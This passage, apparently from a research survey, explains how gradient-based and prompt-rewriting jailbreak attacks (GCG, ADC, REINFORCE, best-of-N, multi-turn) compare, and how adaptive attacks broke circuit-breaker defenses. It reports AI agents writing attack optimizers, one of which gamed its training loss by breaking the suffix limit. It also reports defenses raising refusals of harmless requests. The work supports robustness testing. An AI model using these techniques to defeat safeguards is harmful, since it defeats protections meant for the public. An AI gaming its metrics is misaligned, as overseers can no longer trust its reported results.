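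Embedding attacks without a size limit have also succeeded on nearly every model in these studies. If they work whether or not adversarial suffixes exist for a model, their success can't show that such suffixes exist. Vicuna does have adversarial suffixes, but the same attack would probably have worked on it even if it had none.

### Why rounding to real tokens fails

The obvious way to turn an adversarial embedding into text is to replace it with the nearest token. In the six-token example, suppose the attack on the first position ends at (0.4, −0.3). The nearest token is still the exclamation mark at (0, 0), so rounding restores the original suffix. If the attack continues in the same direction to (8, −6), the nearest token is "blue" at (3, −1), which is about 7 units away and made the loss worse.

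Both problems occur in real models. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) makes small changes to embeddings to help a model learn a series of tasks. It reports that every changed embedding was still closest to its original token, so rounding would have undone all the changes.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, studied the problem with larger changes. Their attack traps a model in endless reasoning, rather than eliciting harmful text, by making words like "Wait" and "But" likely after each sentence. With one adversarial embedding in front of the question, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama reached the limit of 4,000 tokens on all 50 math problems, compared with 2% of them normally. Rounding the embedding to the nearest token typically returned the loss to its level before the attack.

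They made several attempts to fix this:

- They added random noise to the embedding during the search, hoping for a solution that would also survive rounding. The search still succeeded with noise ten times as large as the typical spread of the numbers in the embedding table, but rounding destroyed those solutions too.
- They rounded every 300 steps and let the search continue from there. The loss jumped each time, and the jumps didn't get smaller.
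- They measured distance in other ways and reduced the number of dimensions before rounding, also without success.

The noise experiment suggests why. This model's embeddings have 4,096 numbers, so noise of that size has a length of about 13, while a typical token embedding has a length of about 1.3. An embedding that works despite that much noise probably lies far outside the region where the token embeddings are. Zhang and colleagues gave up on finding text and replaced one token's entry in the embedding table with their solution. This attack works only if the victim runs the altered model.

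None of this rules out a token with the same effect. Rounding tests only the nearest token at each position, and distance in embedding space is a poor predictor of how a token will affect the loss. With one position, an exhaustive search would have needed only one try per token in the vocabulary.

### Searching over mixtures of tokens

A better approach is to keep the search close to real tokens from the start. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2024) adapts the standard attack on images, which alternates between following the gradient and projecting the result back onto the set of allowed inputs. Each position can hold a mixture of tokens instead of exactly one. Every token in the vocabulary gets a weight, and the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The position's embedding is the weighted average of the token embeddings,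 so it can't drift far from them as a free embedding can.

Suppose a position is 50% "apple", 30% "river" and 20% "seven". One step of the search goes as follows:

1. Follow the gradient. This might change the weights to 0.8, 0.4 and −0.1, which is no longer a valid mixture.
2. Move to the nearest valid mixture, which is 0.7, 0.3 and 0. "Seven" has dropped out entirely, and over many steps most of the vocabulary does the same.
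3. If the weights are still spread too evenly, push them apart, for example to 0.8 and 0.2. The limit on how evenly they may be spread becomes stricter at the start of the search.
4. Take the heaviest token at each position, here "apple", and measure the loss of this real suffix. Keep the best real suffix found so far.

The last step matters because the search counts as successful only if it finds text that someone could type. In one run on the Falcon model, the method narrowed the choice from about 65,000 tokens per position to about 10.

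On Vicuna, Geisler and colleagues reached an ASR of 87% with one minute of computing per request, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. GBDA also works with mixtures of tokens but doesn't push its probabilities towards a single token. They had tuned their method and GBDA on Vicuna, and they scored replies with a list of refusal phrases. Still, all three attacks searched for real tokens in the same model, so the difference between 40% and 87% must come from the search. They also report that good real suffixes were much harder to find than good mixtures, and that the search sometimes went many steps without finding a better one.

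Other attacks increase the pressure towards single tokens during the search. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) does this with a penalty on mixtures of tokens when attacking models that grade reasoning steps. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) lowers a temperature over time, so that each mixture gradually becomes one token. This method, Soft-GCG, took 2.5 minutes on Llama-2, compared with 81 minutes for GCG, and succeeded at least as often.

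That comparison relied on a list of refusal phrases, which another experiment in the same paper shows can be misleading. By that measure, 39% of Llama-2's replies to harmful requests with no suffix counted as successes, as did 76% of its replies to requests with a GCG suffix. A stricter judge found no harmful replies in either set. Soft-GCG may therefore be good at removing refusal phrases without getting many harmful answers.

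On Google's Gemma 3 models, Soft-GCG's success rate fell with model size, from 58% at 1 billion parameters to 34% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. Cakar and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent refusal in a more distributed way, but the zero could equally mean that 500 steps weren't enough for the largest model. Gemma's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, which they mention as another possible obstacle, can't explain the decline because all the Gemma 3 models share it. Nasr and colleagues say gradient attacks on text are generally unreliable because continuous values have to be converted to tokens. These newer methods have reduced that problem but not removed it.

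### Counting what the attacker controls

Fort's alternative explanation for the gap is that token attackers do worse simply because they control less. A token attacker chooses each token from some 50,000 options, while an embedding attacker sets hundreds or thousands of numbers for each embedding. If determining one bit of output takes a certain number of bits of input, embedding attacks should be much stronger on any model, whether or not it has weaknesses that token searches miss.

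To measure this, he tried to make models write strings of random tokens. He used 300 steps of gradient descent to change the embeddings at the start of a random text, and recorded the longest target string he could force half the time. This length grew in proportion to the number of embeddings he controlled. In Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, each embedding controlled about 24 output tokens. In the two largest Pythia models he tested, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, each controlled over 100.

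For comparison, he attacked Pythia-70M with real tokens. He went through the positions in order, trying every token in the vocabulary at each one and keeping the best. Forcing a single output token took about 12 input tokens, and forcing four took about 33. He sums this up as 0.12 output tokens per input token, so an embedding controlled about 200 times as much output as a token did.

His theory predicts the token figure from the embedding figure:

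k_token = k × log₂(V) / (d × p)

Here k is the number of output tokens that one embedding controls, V is the vocabulary size, d is the number of values in an embedding, and p is the number of bits per value. For Pythia-70M, k is 24.2, log₂(50,304) is 15.6, and d × p is 512 × 16 = 8,192. The prediction is 24.2 × 15.6 / 8,192, or about 0.05, and the measured value of 0.12 is 2.6 times as high. The attacker needed about 22 bits of embedding to control one bit of output, but only about 8 bits of tokens. Fort finds this difference plausible because models learn from tokens and never encounter arbitrary embeddings in training.

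An error of 2.6 is small next to a gap of 200, so the difference in control can account for most of the gap in this experiment. This difference also makes the results of Schwinn and colleagues less surprising. If Llama-2's embeddings were as effective as Pythia's, a single embedding could control around 200 arbitrary tokens, far more than an agreeable opening requires.

The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because it comes from one very small model and the prediction depends on p. Fort suspects that the model doesn't use all 16 bits of each value. With 8 bits the prediction would be 0.09, and with about 6 it would match the measurement exactly.

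The figure of 0.12 output tokens per input token comes from one greedy pass through the positions, and a better search could only raise it. The ceiling is about 1, because ten input tokens can't select among more outputs than there are ten-token inputs, so the greedy pass could have missed many solutions. In the random-string test in *Claudini*, 15-token inputs could make Qwen 2.5 write ten chosen tokens almost perfectly, a ratio of 0.67. A model that follows instructions can also copy the target from its prompt. Fort's formula describes how much control an attack had in his experiments, not the limit of what token sequences can do.

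Forcing a model to output random tokens also differs from overcoming a refusal. At 0.12 output tokens per suffix token, a 20-token suffix would control only two or three output tokens, yet GCG regularly gets much longer openings out of Llama-2 with a suffix of that length. It can do so because the opening is ordinary English that repeats the request, so the attacker has to steer the model away from refusing but not specify each word. Nobody has measured how many bits it takes to prevent the refusal.

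### Whether embedding attacks predict token attacks

Even if a successful embedding attack doesn't prove that an adversarial prompt exists, models that resist embedding attacks better might also resist text attacks better. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested this on 33 open models with 300 harmful requests. They combined six attacks, including GCG, human-written templates and prompts from another language model, to get 727 candidate prompts per request, and made over 7 million attempts in total. The combined attack succeeded on a request if two separate judge models considered any candidate successful.

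They then checked how well three much faster tests predicted these results. The first was an embedding attack. The second, prefilling, starts the model's reply with an agreeable opening. The third sends the harmful request without any attack. On one high-end chip, the combined attack took 29 minutes per request, the embedding attack took 5 seconds, and the other two took 1 second each.

The embedding attack predicted the success rate of the combined attack well, with a linear correlation of 0.87. But plain requests ranked models from different families at least as well. Their rank correlation with the combined attack was 0.94 (1 would mean identical rankings), compared with 0.90 for the embedding attack and 0.79 for prefilling. Plain requests also did at least as well as the other tests at ranking variants of Llama-3.

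This undermines the idea that embedding attacks predict text attacks because they detect hidden adversarial prompts. A plain request involves no search, so it can't detect such prompts. A simpler explanation is that safety training varies in quality, and models with better training do better on every test. The embedding attack may measure little more than the quality of that training.

The embedding attack has practical advantages over plain requests. Most models complied with fewer than 5% of plain requests, so we can use those rates to rank the models but not to estimate how often a determined attacker would succeed. The embedding attack also ranked the models better when there were fewer than 50 requests, because a fairly robust model may refuse every plain request in such a small sample.

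More fundamentally, these correlations can't settle whether undiscovered adversarial prompts exist, because the combined attack counts only prompts that its six methods found. If an embedding attack succeeds on 90% of requests and the combined attack on 10%, the other 80% may have undiscovered adversarial prompts or none at all, and the correlation would be the same either way.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found a similar relationship in 65 versions of Llama-3 from which they had tried to remove dangerous biology knowledge. Versions that revealed more of this knowledge under embedding attacks also tended to reveal more under the best of five text attacks. Each attack had to work on any question, so it couldn't just force a particular answer. But most of the versions were snapshots from eight training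 runs, one for each removal method. Some snapshots came from much later in training than others, which would make them more resistant to both kinds of attack and produce a correlation by itself.

### Both success rates on the same models

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, from May 2026, includes both kinds of attack on three models, with harmful requests from the same benchmark.

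| Model | Embedding attack, 10 steps | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 72.1% | 49.4% |
| Llama-2, 7B | 49.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 35.6% | 5.0% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, though three models would do so by chance one time in six. The embedding attack succeeded about 1.5 times as often as GCG on Qwen 2.5 and 7 times as often on Qwen 3, the newest of the three. Fort's theory would have to explain this variation by differences in how many bits it takes to control each model. Other possible explanations are that GCG searches less effectively on Qwen 3 or that Qwen 3 has fewer adversarial suffixes to find.

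The embedding attacks and GCG are only roughly comparable. The embedding attacks changed the request's own embeddings within a limited distance, whereas GCG added a suffix. The embedding tests also excluded requests that the model answered without any attack. Some of GCG's successes needed no search, since random suffixes succeeded on 8.1% of requests for Llama-2, almost half of GCG's rate, and on 5.9% for Qwen 2.5.

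### When an embedding attack fails

A failed embedding attack could be more informative than a successful one. Every 20-token suffix is a sequence of 20 embeddings, so if no sequence of 20 embeddings made a model comply with a request, no 20-token suffix could either. Embedding searches are far more effective than token searches, so a failed embedding search is better evidence that no working suffix exists than a failed token search. This is one reason some researchers train models against embedding attacks.

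The inference works only if the embedding attack is allowed to use every point that a token attack could. An attack that must stay close to the original embeddings excludes most other tokens, so its failure doesn't show whether those tokens would work. The attack also has to run long enough. On Qwen 3, *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* reports an embedding success rate of 12.6% for one step and 35.6% for ten, so stopping after one step would miss most of the requests on which the attack could succeed.

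## Weak optimizer, wrong objective or too narrow a search: three ways an attack can fall short

An embedding attack may fail just because it stopped too soon. Token attacks can fail for more reasons, including three different kinds of weakness. The optimizer may be bad at lowering the loss. The objective may be wrong, so that a lower loss brings the attacker no closer to a harmful reply. Or the search may be too narrow, covering only one kind of prompt when the model is vulnerable to another.

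Researchers can separate these faults by changing one part of an attack at a time. To test the optimizer, they swap in another algorithm but keep the objective, suffix length and compute the same. To test the objective, they keep the algorithm and change what it tries to make the model write. To test the search space, they change which prompts the attack can try. If the success rate goes up, the part they changed caused at least some of the earlier failures.

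The final loss also helps show why an attack failed. If it is close to zero and the reply is still harmless, the optimizer worked and the objective is wrong. If it is high, either the optimizer missed a good suffix or there was none to find.

### A better algorithm for the same task

Hu, Yu and colleagues describe a search called ADC in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*. ADC kept GCG's objective and its 20-token suffix. Like projected gradient descent, it lets each position hold a weighted mixture of tokens, but each mixture must become a single real token by the end. Narrowing the mixtures too early removes the freedom that makes them useful, and if the search waits too long, rounding them to real tokens undoes its progress.

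ADC therefore ties the narrowing to how well the attack is going. After each gradient step, it counts the target tokens that the model still gets wrong. If there are w of them, it keeps only the S largest weights at each position, where

S = exp(w)

For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this gives the following limits:

| Target tokens still wrong | Tokens allowed in each mixture |
|---|---|
| 11 or more | All 32,000 |
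| 5 | About 148 |
| 2 | About 7 |
| 1 | 2 or 3 |
| 0 | 1 |

At every step, ADC also takes the heaviest token at each position and checks whether this real suffix works.

With its adaptive limit on tokens per position, ADC succeeded on 96% of the requests to Llama-2. With a fixed limit of one, two or three tokens, it succeeded on 29%, 62% and 0% respectively. ADC also relies on momentum, in which each step continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. Without momentum, it succeeded on 4% of requests, and a test using only that version would have made Llama-2 look almost immune to suffixes.

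On 520 harmful requests to Llama-2, GCG succeeded 53.8% of the time, while ADC succeeded 96.2% of the time with slightly less compute. If the judge classified the responses correctly, a working 20-token suffix existed for at least nine in ten of the requests on which GCG failed.

However, ADC had more chances to succeed than GCG. ADC runs 16 searches at once for up to 5,000 steps and stops at the first success, so it can check up to 80,000 suffixes, while GCG keeps only one suffix at each of its 500 steps. Hu and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which the model had to reproduce one of 574 harmful strings exactly. On Llama-2, ADC succeeded for 32.6% of the strings and GCG for 41.3%. ADC+, which adds 100 steps of GCG if ADC fails, reached 75.4% with a third less compute than GCG alone. This suggests that ADC+ is a better optimizer than GCG, but ADC's big lead in jailbreaking Llama-2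 is probably due in part to its extra chances.

### Algorithms that AI agents wrote

The agents in *Claudini* based their best methods for random targets on ADC. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 independently added the same trick from another attack, weakening the gradient in certain layers of the model. The researchers then tried these methods on a task and a model that the agents had never worked with. The attack had to make Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3 trained to ignore instructions that a third party plants in a document, print a particular word instead of doing what the user asked.

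All the methods could use 20 suffix tokens and 10¹⁸ FLOPs for each of 50 test cases. The best earlier method, after automatic tuning, succeeded on 82% of them, and the best methods designed by Claude and Kimi succeeded on 100%. All nine of the earlier method's failures were therefore due to its optimizer. The objective can't have caused them, because the attacks were optimized to make the model print the word, and success was measured by whether it did.

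*Claudini* also tested attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons about whether a message breaks a given policy, then labels it. The 30-token suffix had to make the model skip its reasoning and approve a harmful request. The agents practiced on one request, with 10¹⁵ FLOPs per attempt. The final test used 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with 300 times as much compute for each.

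| Method | Loss on practice request | Loss on new requests | Success on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 33 earlier methods | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Agent's method, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agent's method, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

The best earlier method failed on 21 requests, at least 13 of which had a working suffix. The comparison is a little less fair than the one on Meta-SecAlign, because the agents had designed their methods for this model.

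The agents mostly recombined published ideas. In the first run, Claude merged a method that averages gradients over many steps with one that favors tokens lying in the direction the gradient points. It then added its own schedule, which changes two tokens at a time for most of the search and one at a time near the end. The second run's best method tests combinations of up to seven promising swaps, and regularly replaces a few tokens of its best suffix at random to escape local minima. The new ideas were mostly similar ways to escape local minima. Access to the older methods helped a lot. On random targets, Claude's lowest practice loss was 0.12 when it started with the full library and 2.12 when it started with only GCG and an internet connection.

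In the first run against the safeguard model, Claude ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions and started to game the training loss. It lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, tried many random seeds and started each search from the best suffix of the previous one. The training loss fell from about 1.2 to 0.03, but these tricks didn't help on new requests. Even if they had, the longer suffix would have made the comparison unfair by enlarging the search space, and reusing earlier suffixes would have done so by leaving out the compute spent finding them. GPT-5.5 used the shortcut of starting from the target, which gave the lowest loss on random strings but did worse on Meta-SecAlign than the best tuned earlier method.

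### When the target opening is the problem

Most suffix searches try to make the model begin with one fixed, agreeable sentence. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) call this objective inconsistent, because getting closer to the target sentence doesn't always get the attacker closer to a harmful reply. They note that even an "all-powerful" optimizer could fail with such an objective. In one of their examples, GCG found a suffix that made Google's Gemma 1.1 begin with the chosen sentence more than 60% of the time, but the model then continued harmlessly.

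The fixed opening can also cause the opposite error. A model might readily comply in its own words but be very unlikely to begin with the attacker's. The search then optimizes for an unnatural sentence and may reject a suffix that would have produced a harmful answer with a different opening.

Changing only the opening sentence that an attack aims for can double its success rate. AdvPrefix, an earlier method by other researchers, picks openings that the particular model is likely to produce and likely to continue harmfully. On Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model, GCG succeeded on 35% of requests with the standard openings and 70% with AdvPrefix's.

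Geisler and colleagues go further and drop the requirement for a particular sentence. Their objective is the average harmfulness of the replies that the model gives to a prompt. They can't differentiate this directly, since a reply is a series of separate token choices, so they use REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning. At each step of the search:

1. The model writes two replies to the current prompt, one with the likeliest token at every position and one with some randomness. The attack adds the usual agreeable opening, extended by the model if it is short, and the likeliest harmful reply it has seen so far, if any.
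2. A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for harmfulness.
3. The attack compares each score with the average of the others.
4. It looks for token swaps that make the more harmful replies likelier and the less harmful ones less likely.

In simplified form, the loss is

L(x) = −Σᵢ (rᵢ − bᵢ) log p(yᵢ | x)

where x is the prompt, yᵢ is a reply, rᵢ is its score and bᵢ is the average score of the other replies. Suppose three replies score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The first is 0.75 above the average of the other two, so the attack tries to make it more likely. The others get weights of −0.3 and −0.45, so the attack steers away from them. Once a harmful reply turns up by chance, the search can pursue it, even if it looks nothing like the opening that the attacker had in mind.

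With the same 20-token suffix, 500 steps and 512 candidates per step, the new objective raised GCG's success rate on all five models tested:

| Model | Fixed opening | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Llama-2, 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Gemma 1.1, 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1, 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Vicuna, 7B | 86% | 95% |

It also got past circuit breakers on many requests where the fixed opening had almost always failed.

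One objection is that the comparison holds the number of steps equal, not the compute. A REINFORCE step took 9.4 times as long on average as an ordinary GCG step, because the model has to generate replies and the attack has to score candidates against longer texts. Geisler and colleagues therefore ran ordinary GCG for 5,000 steps on two of the models. On Llama 3, the REINFORCE version still did better for most running times.

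A more serious worry is that the attack may exploit the judge's mistakes, since the same judge guided the search and scored the final replies. A test of the REINFORCE objective with projected gradient descent used one judge for the search and another for scoring. On the smaller Gemma model, the guiding judge accepted 96% of the replies, which were cut off at 128 tokens, but the scoring judge accepted only 70%. With the fixed opening as the objective, the rates were 66% and 58%. Some of the gain from REINFORCE may therefore come from the judge's mistakes, but probably not most of it on Llama 3, where AdvPrefix did nearly as well without using a judge during the search.

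Geisler and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from better gradients or from choosing better among the candidates. They proposed token swaps at random and used the new objective only to pick the best one. On Llama 3, this beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. Proposing swaps with the old gradient also worked well when they used the new objective to pick among them. On this model, then, how the attack compared suffixes mattered more than how it proposed them.

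The REINFORCE version of GCG is poor at pure optimization. *Claudini* replaced its harmfulness score with the share of target tokens that the model got right, then tested it on random target strings. Its average loss was about 16, compared with 4.4 for ordinary GCG. Models almost never produce a given random string by chance, so the method had no successes to reinforce. It is strong against chatbots because many different replies can count as harmful.

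### Counting more than one reply

Researchers usually test an attack by generating a single reply, choosing the most likely token at each position. If that reply is a refusal, they count the attack as a failure, even if the model would comply one time in 20 when it samples tokens from its predicted probabilities, as deployed chatbots usually do.

In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) treat the number of replies as part of the attack. An attack succeeds if the most harmful of n replies scores above a threshold. So that attackers can't improve their score just by using more compute, they fix a total budget in FLOPs and ask how to divide it between improving the prompt and drawing replies.

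Standard attacks divide it very unevenly. GCG spends less than 0.01% of its compute on the final reply. According to *Tail-aware Adversarial Attacks* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, one GCG step costs about as much as 90 replies of 256 tokens. These are the success rates of GCG with one random reply and with 50:

| Model | 1 reply | 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
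| Gemma 3, 1B | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 32% | 65% |
| Llama-2, 7B, trained to recover from bad openings | 6% | 37% |
| Llama 3, 8B, with circuit breakers | 3% | 11% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 if the tester draws one reply, but less safe if the tester draws 50. Drawing more replies can never lower the success rate, and it gives the judge more chances to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one, so a higher rate alone doesn't prove much. More convincing evidence comes from comparing attacks at equal compute. Beyer and colleagues moved compute from optimization to sampling and raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points, or matched the standard attack with up to 100 times less compute.

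They also found that optimizing a suffix mostly makes refusals rarer. Among the replies that weren't refusals, the share that was harmful hardly changed, as would be expected from an objective that rewards only an agreeable opening. Three other attacks, PAIR, AutoDAN and BEAST, did not consistently produce better prompts as they went on, so some of their apparent progress may come only from trying many times.

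The best objective depends on how many replies the attacker will sample. Beyer and colleagues tested one that has no target sentence and instead makes the first word of the reply as unpredictable as possible. After five steps of GCG on Llama 3.1, it produced a harmful answer about as often as the fixed-opening objective when the attacker sampled one reply, 23% against 22%. With 50 replies, its success rate was 64% against 46%.

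A low attack success rate measured from one reply per prompt is weak evidence of robustness, even against the suffixes the search found. If a suffix makes the model comply one time in 50, the model is robust to it only if the definition of robustness allows a 2% failure rate. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that models that look robust in ordinary tests can be much riskier when attackers sample many times.

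### Other kinds of prompt

A suffix attack leaves the harmful request in plain words and changes only the text after it. PAIR and a related attack, TAP, instead use a second language model to write prompts, for example as a story or a professional inquiry, and revise them after each refusal. Hu and colleagues compare both kinds of attack on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Other researchers had trained the model Zephyr-R2D2 specifically to resist adversarial token sequences.

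| Attack | Llama-2, 7B | Zephyr-R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 34.5% | 0% |
| ADC+ suffix | 92% | 26.5% |
| PAIR, rewritten request | 7.5% | 57.5% |
| TAP, rewritten request | 5.5% | 76.5% |

A tester who used only suffixes would rank Zephyr-R2D2 as much safer than the other model, while one who used only rewritten requests would rank it as less safe. GCG's success rate of zero on Zephyr-R2D2 was partly due to its optimizer, since ADC+ found working suffixes for about a quarter of the requests. But TAP, which rewrites requests, succeeded nearly three times as often as ADC+. TAP succeeded where ADC+ failed on at least half of the requests, so a tester who tried only these suffix attacks would have missed much of the model's weakness.

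However, TAP's success doesn't show that ADC+ missed any suffixes. TAP rewrites the request, while ADC+ adds 20 tokens to it, and a model can be vulnerable to one attack and immune to the other. Erase-and-check, for example, can guarantee protection against short suffixes but not against role-plays. Zephyr-R2D2 has no such guarantee, so a working suffix may or may not exist for the requests on which ADC+ failed. TAP's result shows only that the model isn't robust to all prompts.

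Even two suffix attacks may search different sets of token sequences. Geisler and colleagues allowed only tokens made of ordinary keyboard characters, and GCG normally discards suffixes that the tokenizer would split differently if someone typed them. The attacks on Meta-SecAlign in *Claudini* had no such check, so some of the successful suffixes might fail as typed text. This doesn't affect the comparison between its algorithms, but the 100% success rate was measured on token sequences and might be lower for text pasted into a document.

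### Which fault explains the most failures

On Llama-2, the optimizer seems to be the main weakness. Hu and colleagues and Geisler and colleagues both used the 200 HarmBench requests and found similar success rates for ordinary GCG, 34.5% and 32%. A better optimizer raised the rate to 92%, compared with 56% for a better objective.

On Llama 3, the objective may matter more than the optimizer. When Geisler and colleagues kept the fixed opening as the objective but replaced GCG with projected gradient descent, the success rate rose from 35% to 57%. Keeping GCG and changing the objective instead raised it to 73%. Projected gradient descent also had 50 free tokens instead of 20, so some of its gain may have come from the extra tokens. For Zephyr-R2D2, restricting the search to suffixes hid the most vulnerability. None of these experiments varied all three parts of an attack on the same model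 with equal compute, so any overall ranking is tentative. The evidence is strongest for weak optimizers, because a better algorithm removed every failure on Meta-SecAlign with nothing else changed.

An optimizer that works better on one model may work worse on another. With the fixed opening, projected gradient descent beat GCG on Llama 3 but did worse on Llama-2 (17% versus 32%). In *Claudini*, the agents' methods also did worse than tuned GCG on random strings for Llama-2. But on Llama 3, which the agents had not used for development, one of their methods reached a loss of 0.40, compared with 2.01 for the best tuned earlier method. If an attack that works well on Qwen or Llama 3 finds nothing on a new model, the tester should check that the attack can solve known-answer problems on that model before taking the failure as a sign of robustness.

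## Adaptive attacks on defenses that had passed earlier tests

The designers of a new defense usually test it with existing attacks and report that nearly all of them fail. Adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned for a particular defense, have broken many defenses whose published attack success rates were near zero, so adversarial prompts for those systems existed all along. But the attackers often changed the kind of prompt as well as the search method, so it is less clear how often the earlier tests missed a working suffix.

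### How circuit breakers work

Researchers have re-tested circuit breakers unusually often. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the defense, and its lead author had also led the work on GCG.

As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its internal state. Ordinary safety training makes the model likely to refuse, but an attacker who prevents the refusal can still reach the internal states that produce harmful text. Circuit breakers are meant to disrupt those states. The designers collected harmful replies and harmless conversations, then trained a copy of the model to lower

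L = a · max(0, cos(h, h′)) + b · ‖g − g′‖

h is the original model's internal state on a harmful text, and h′ is the new model's state on the same text. g and g′ are the two models' states on a harmless text. The cosine is 1 if two states point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If h were (3, 4), a new state of (4, −3) would be at right angles to it, which would bring the first term to zero. The second term keeps the new model close to the old one on harmless text. During training, a falls to half its starting value, and b rises from almost zero to that same value.

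If the altered model starts a harmful reply, it should lapse into a refusal or nonsense, whatever prompt led it there. In one check, the designers supplied the start of a harmful reply themselves, and the internal states of the altered Llama-3 moved away from those of the original model before it generated any text.

These are some of the original attack success rates. R2D2 is short for Zephyr-R2D2, the Mistral-based model trained to resist GCG.

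| Attack | Mistral | R2D2 | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama-3 | Llama-3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR, rewritten request | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Reply started by the attacker | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

Training R2D2 against GCG had protected it mainly against GCG, while circuit breakers seemed to work against every attack. Against Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 that combined circuit breakers with other methods, the embedding attack succeeded 7.9% of the time and all other attacks had a 0% success rate.

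### What broke circuit breakers

The embedding results were the most impressive, because the designers considered that attack unrealistically strong. They were also the most suspicious, because an attacker with no limit on the input should always succeed, according to the rule Athalye and colleagues gave for images. That rule may not apply exactly to harmful text, but here it would have correctly cast doubt on the results. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports that a later embedding attack broke both released models every time.

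The new attack used a different optimizer, started from different embeddings and counted more replies per request. None of these changes gave the attacker more access to the model, so the original figures of 15.7% and 9.6% reflected how the designers had run the attack. Counting more replies may explain part of the increase, as it did in the earlier embedding attacks on Llama-2. Success with embeddings did not show that an attacker could break the defense with text.

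Suffixes at first did badly against circuit breakers. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes a model that writes suffixes instead of searching for them. The paper trained Llama-2 with circuit breakers and tried 200 suffixes per request. The attack succeeded on none of the 100 test requests and on 10 of 520 requests from another set. However, the suffix writer had been optimized against Llama-2 without the defense, so this was hardly an adaptive attack.

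Geisler and colleagues then changed the objective. GCG succeeded on 2% of 200 requests to Llama-3 with circuit breakers when its target was a fixed agreeable opening, and on 23% when it used the REINFORCE objective, which rewards any harmful reply. Both searches used 20-token suffixes and ran for 500 steps. If the judge was right, at least 42 of the 200 requests had a working suffix that ordinary GCG had missed.

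They also report a success rate of 50%, the figure in the paper's abstract. To get it, they gave the search a harmful reply they had already obtained from the undefended Llama-3, and they tested only requests for which they had such a reply. The difference between 2% and 50% therefore reflects both a better attack and an easier set of requests. The replies also often degenerated into stuttering towards the end, so the defense still had some effect.

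Attacks that used readable prompts got further. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), the attack sends the same request thousands of times with letters shuffled, capitalized at random or slightly altered. With 10,000 tries per request, it broke Llama-3 with circuit breakers on 52% of 159 requests. The researchers checked the apparent successes by hand, which matters because the judge had up to 10,000 chances per request to make a mistake. The same attack broke the undefended Llama 3.1 on 94%, so circuit breakers probably provided some real protection, although the two base models weren't identical. After the researchers tuned the system prompt, the attack also broke Cygnet on 67% of requests.

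The designers had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends only one message. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers and let them send several messages. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three could try each one. The testers succeeded on 70.4% of 240 requests to Cygnet. On circuit breakers and two other open defenses, their success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. About 92% of their successful attacks took more than one message. They broke Cygnet more often than plain circuit breakers, although Cygnet had looked safer in automated tests.

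*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that Crescendo also got past circuit breakers. Crescendo is automated, with an attacking model that leads up to the harmful request over as many as ten turns.

Finally, Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench requests in 2025 with reinforcement learning. Their attacker was a language model with no safety training. It wrote a prompt, saw the defended model's reply and a score, and revised the prompt, five times per session. It ran 32 sessions for each request, and training then adjusted its weights to favor the approaches that scored best. The score combined the probability of a target reply with a judge's rating of harmfulness. Such an attacker can learn to exploit the judge, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

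Circuit breakers are therefore not robust to arbitrary text. The evidence that they are vulnerable to suffixes is weaker, because the one full test with an adapted objective found working suffixes for fewer than a quarter of the requests. Working suffixes may also exist for the remaining requests, but the 100% result can't show this, since that attacker could write any prompt.

The original tests may also have understated how often the defense makes a model refuse harmless requests. The designers found that it raised Llama-3's refusals of harmless messages from 2.2% to 6.2%. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a blog post from a few days after the models came out, reports an increase from 4% to 38.5% on harmless requests chosen to sound suspicious. Some of the resistance to attacks may come from refusing anything that resembles a harmful request, which would make it less impressive, though still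 real.

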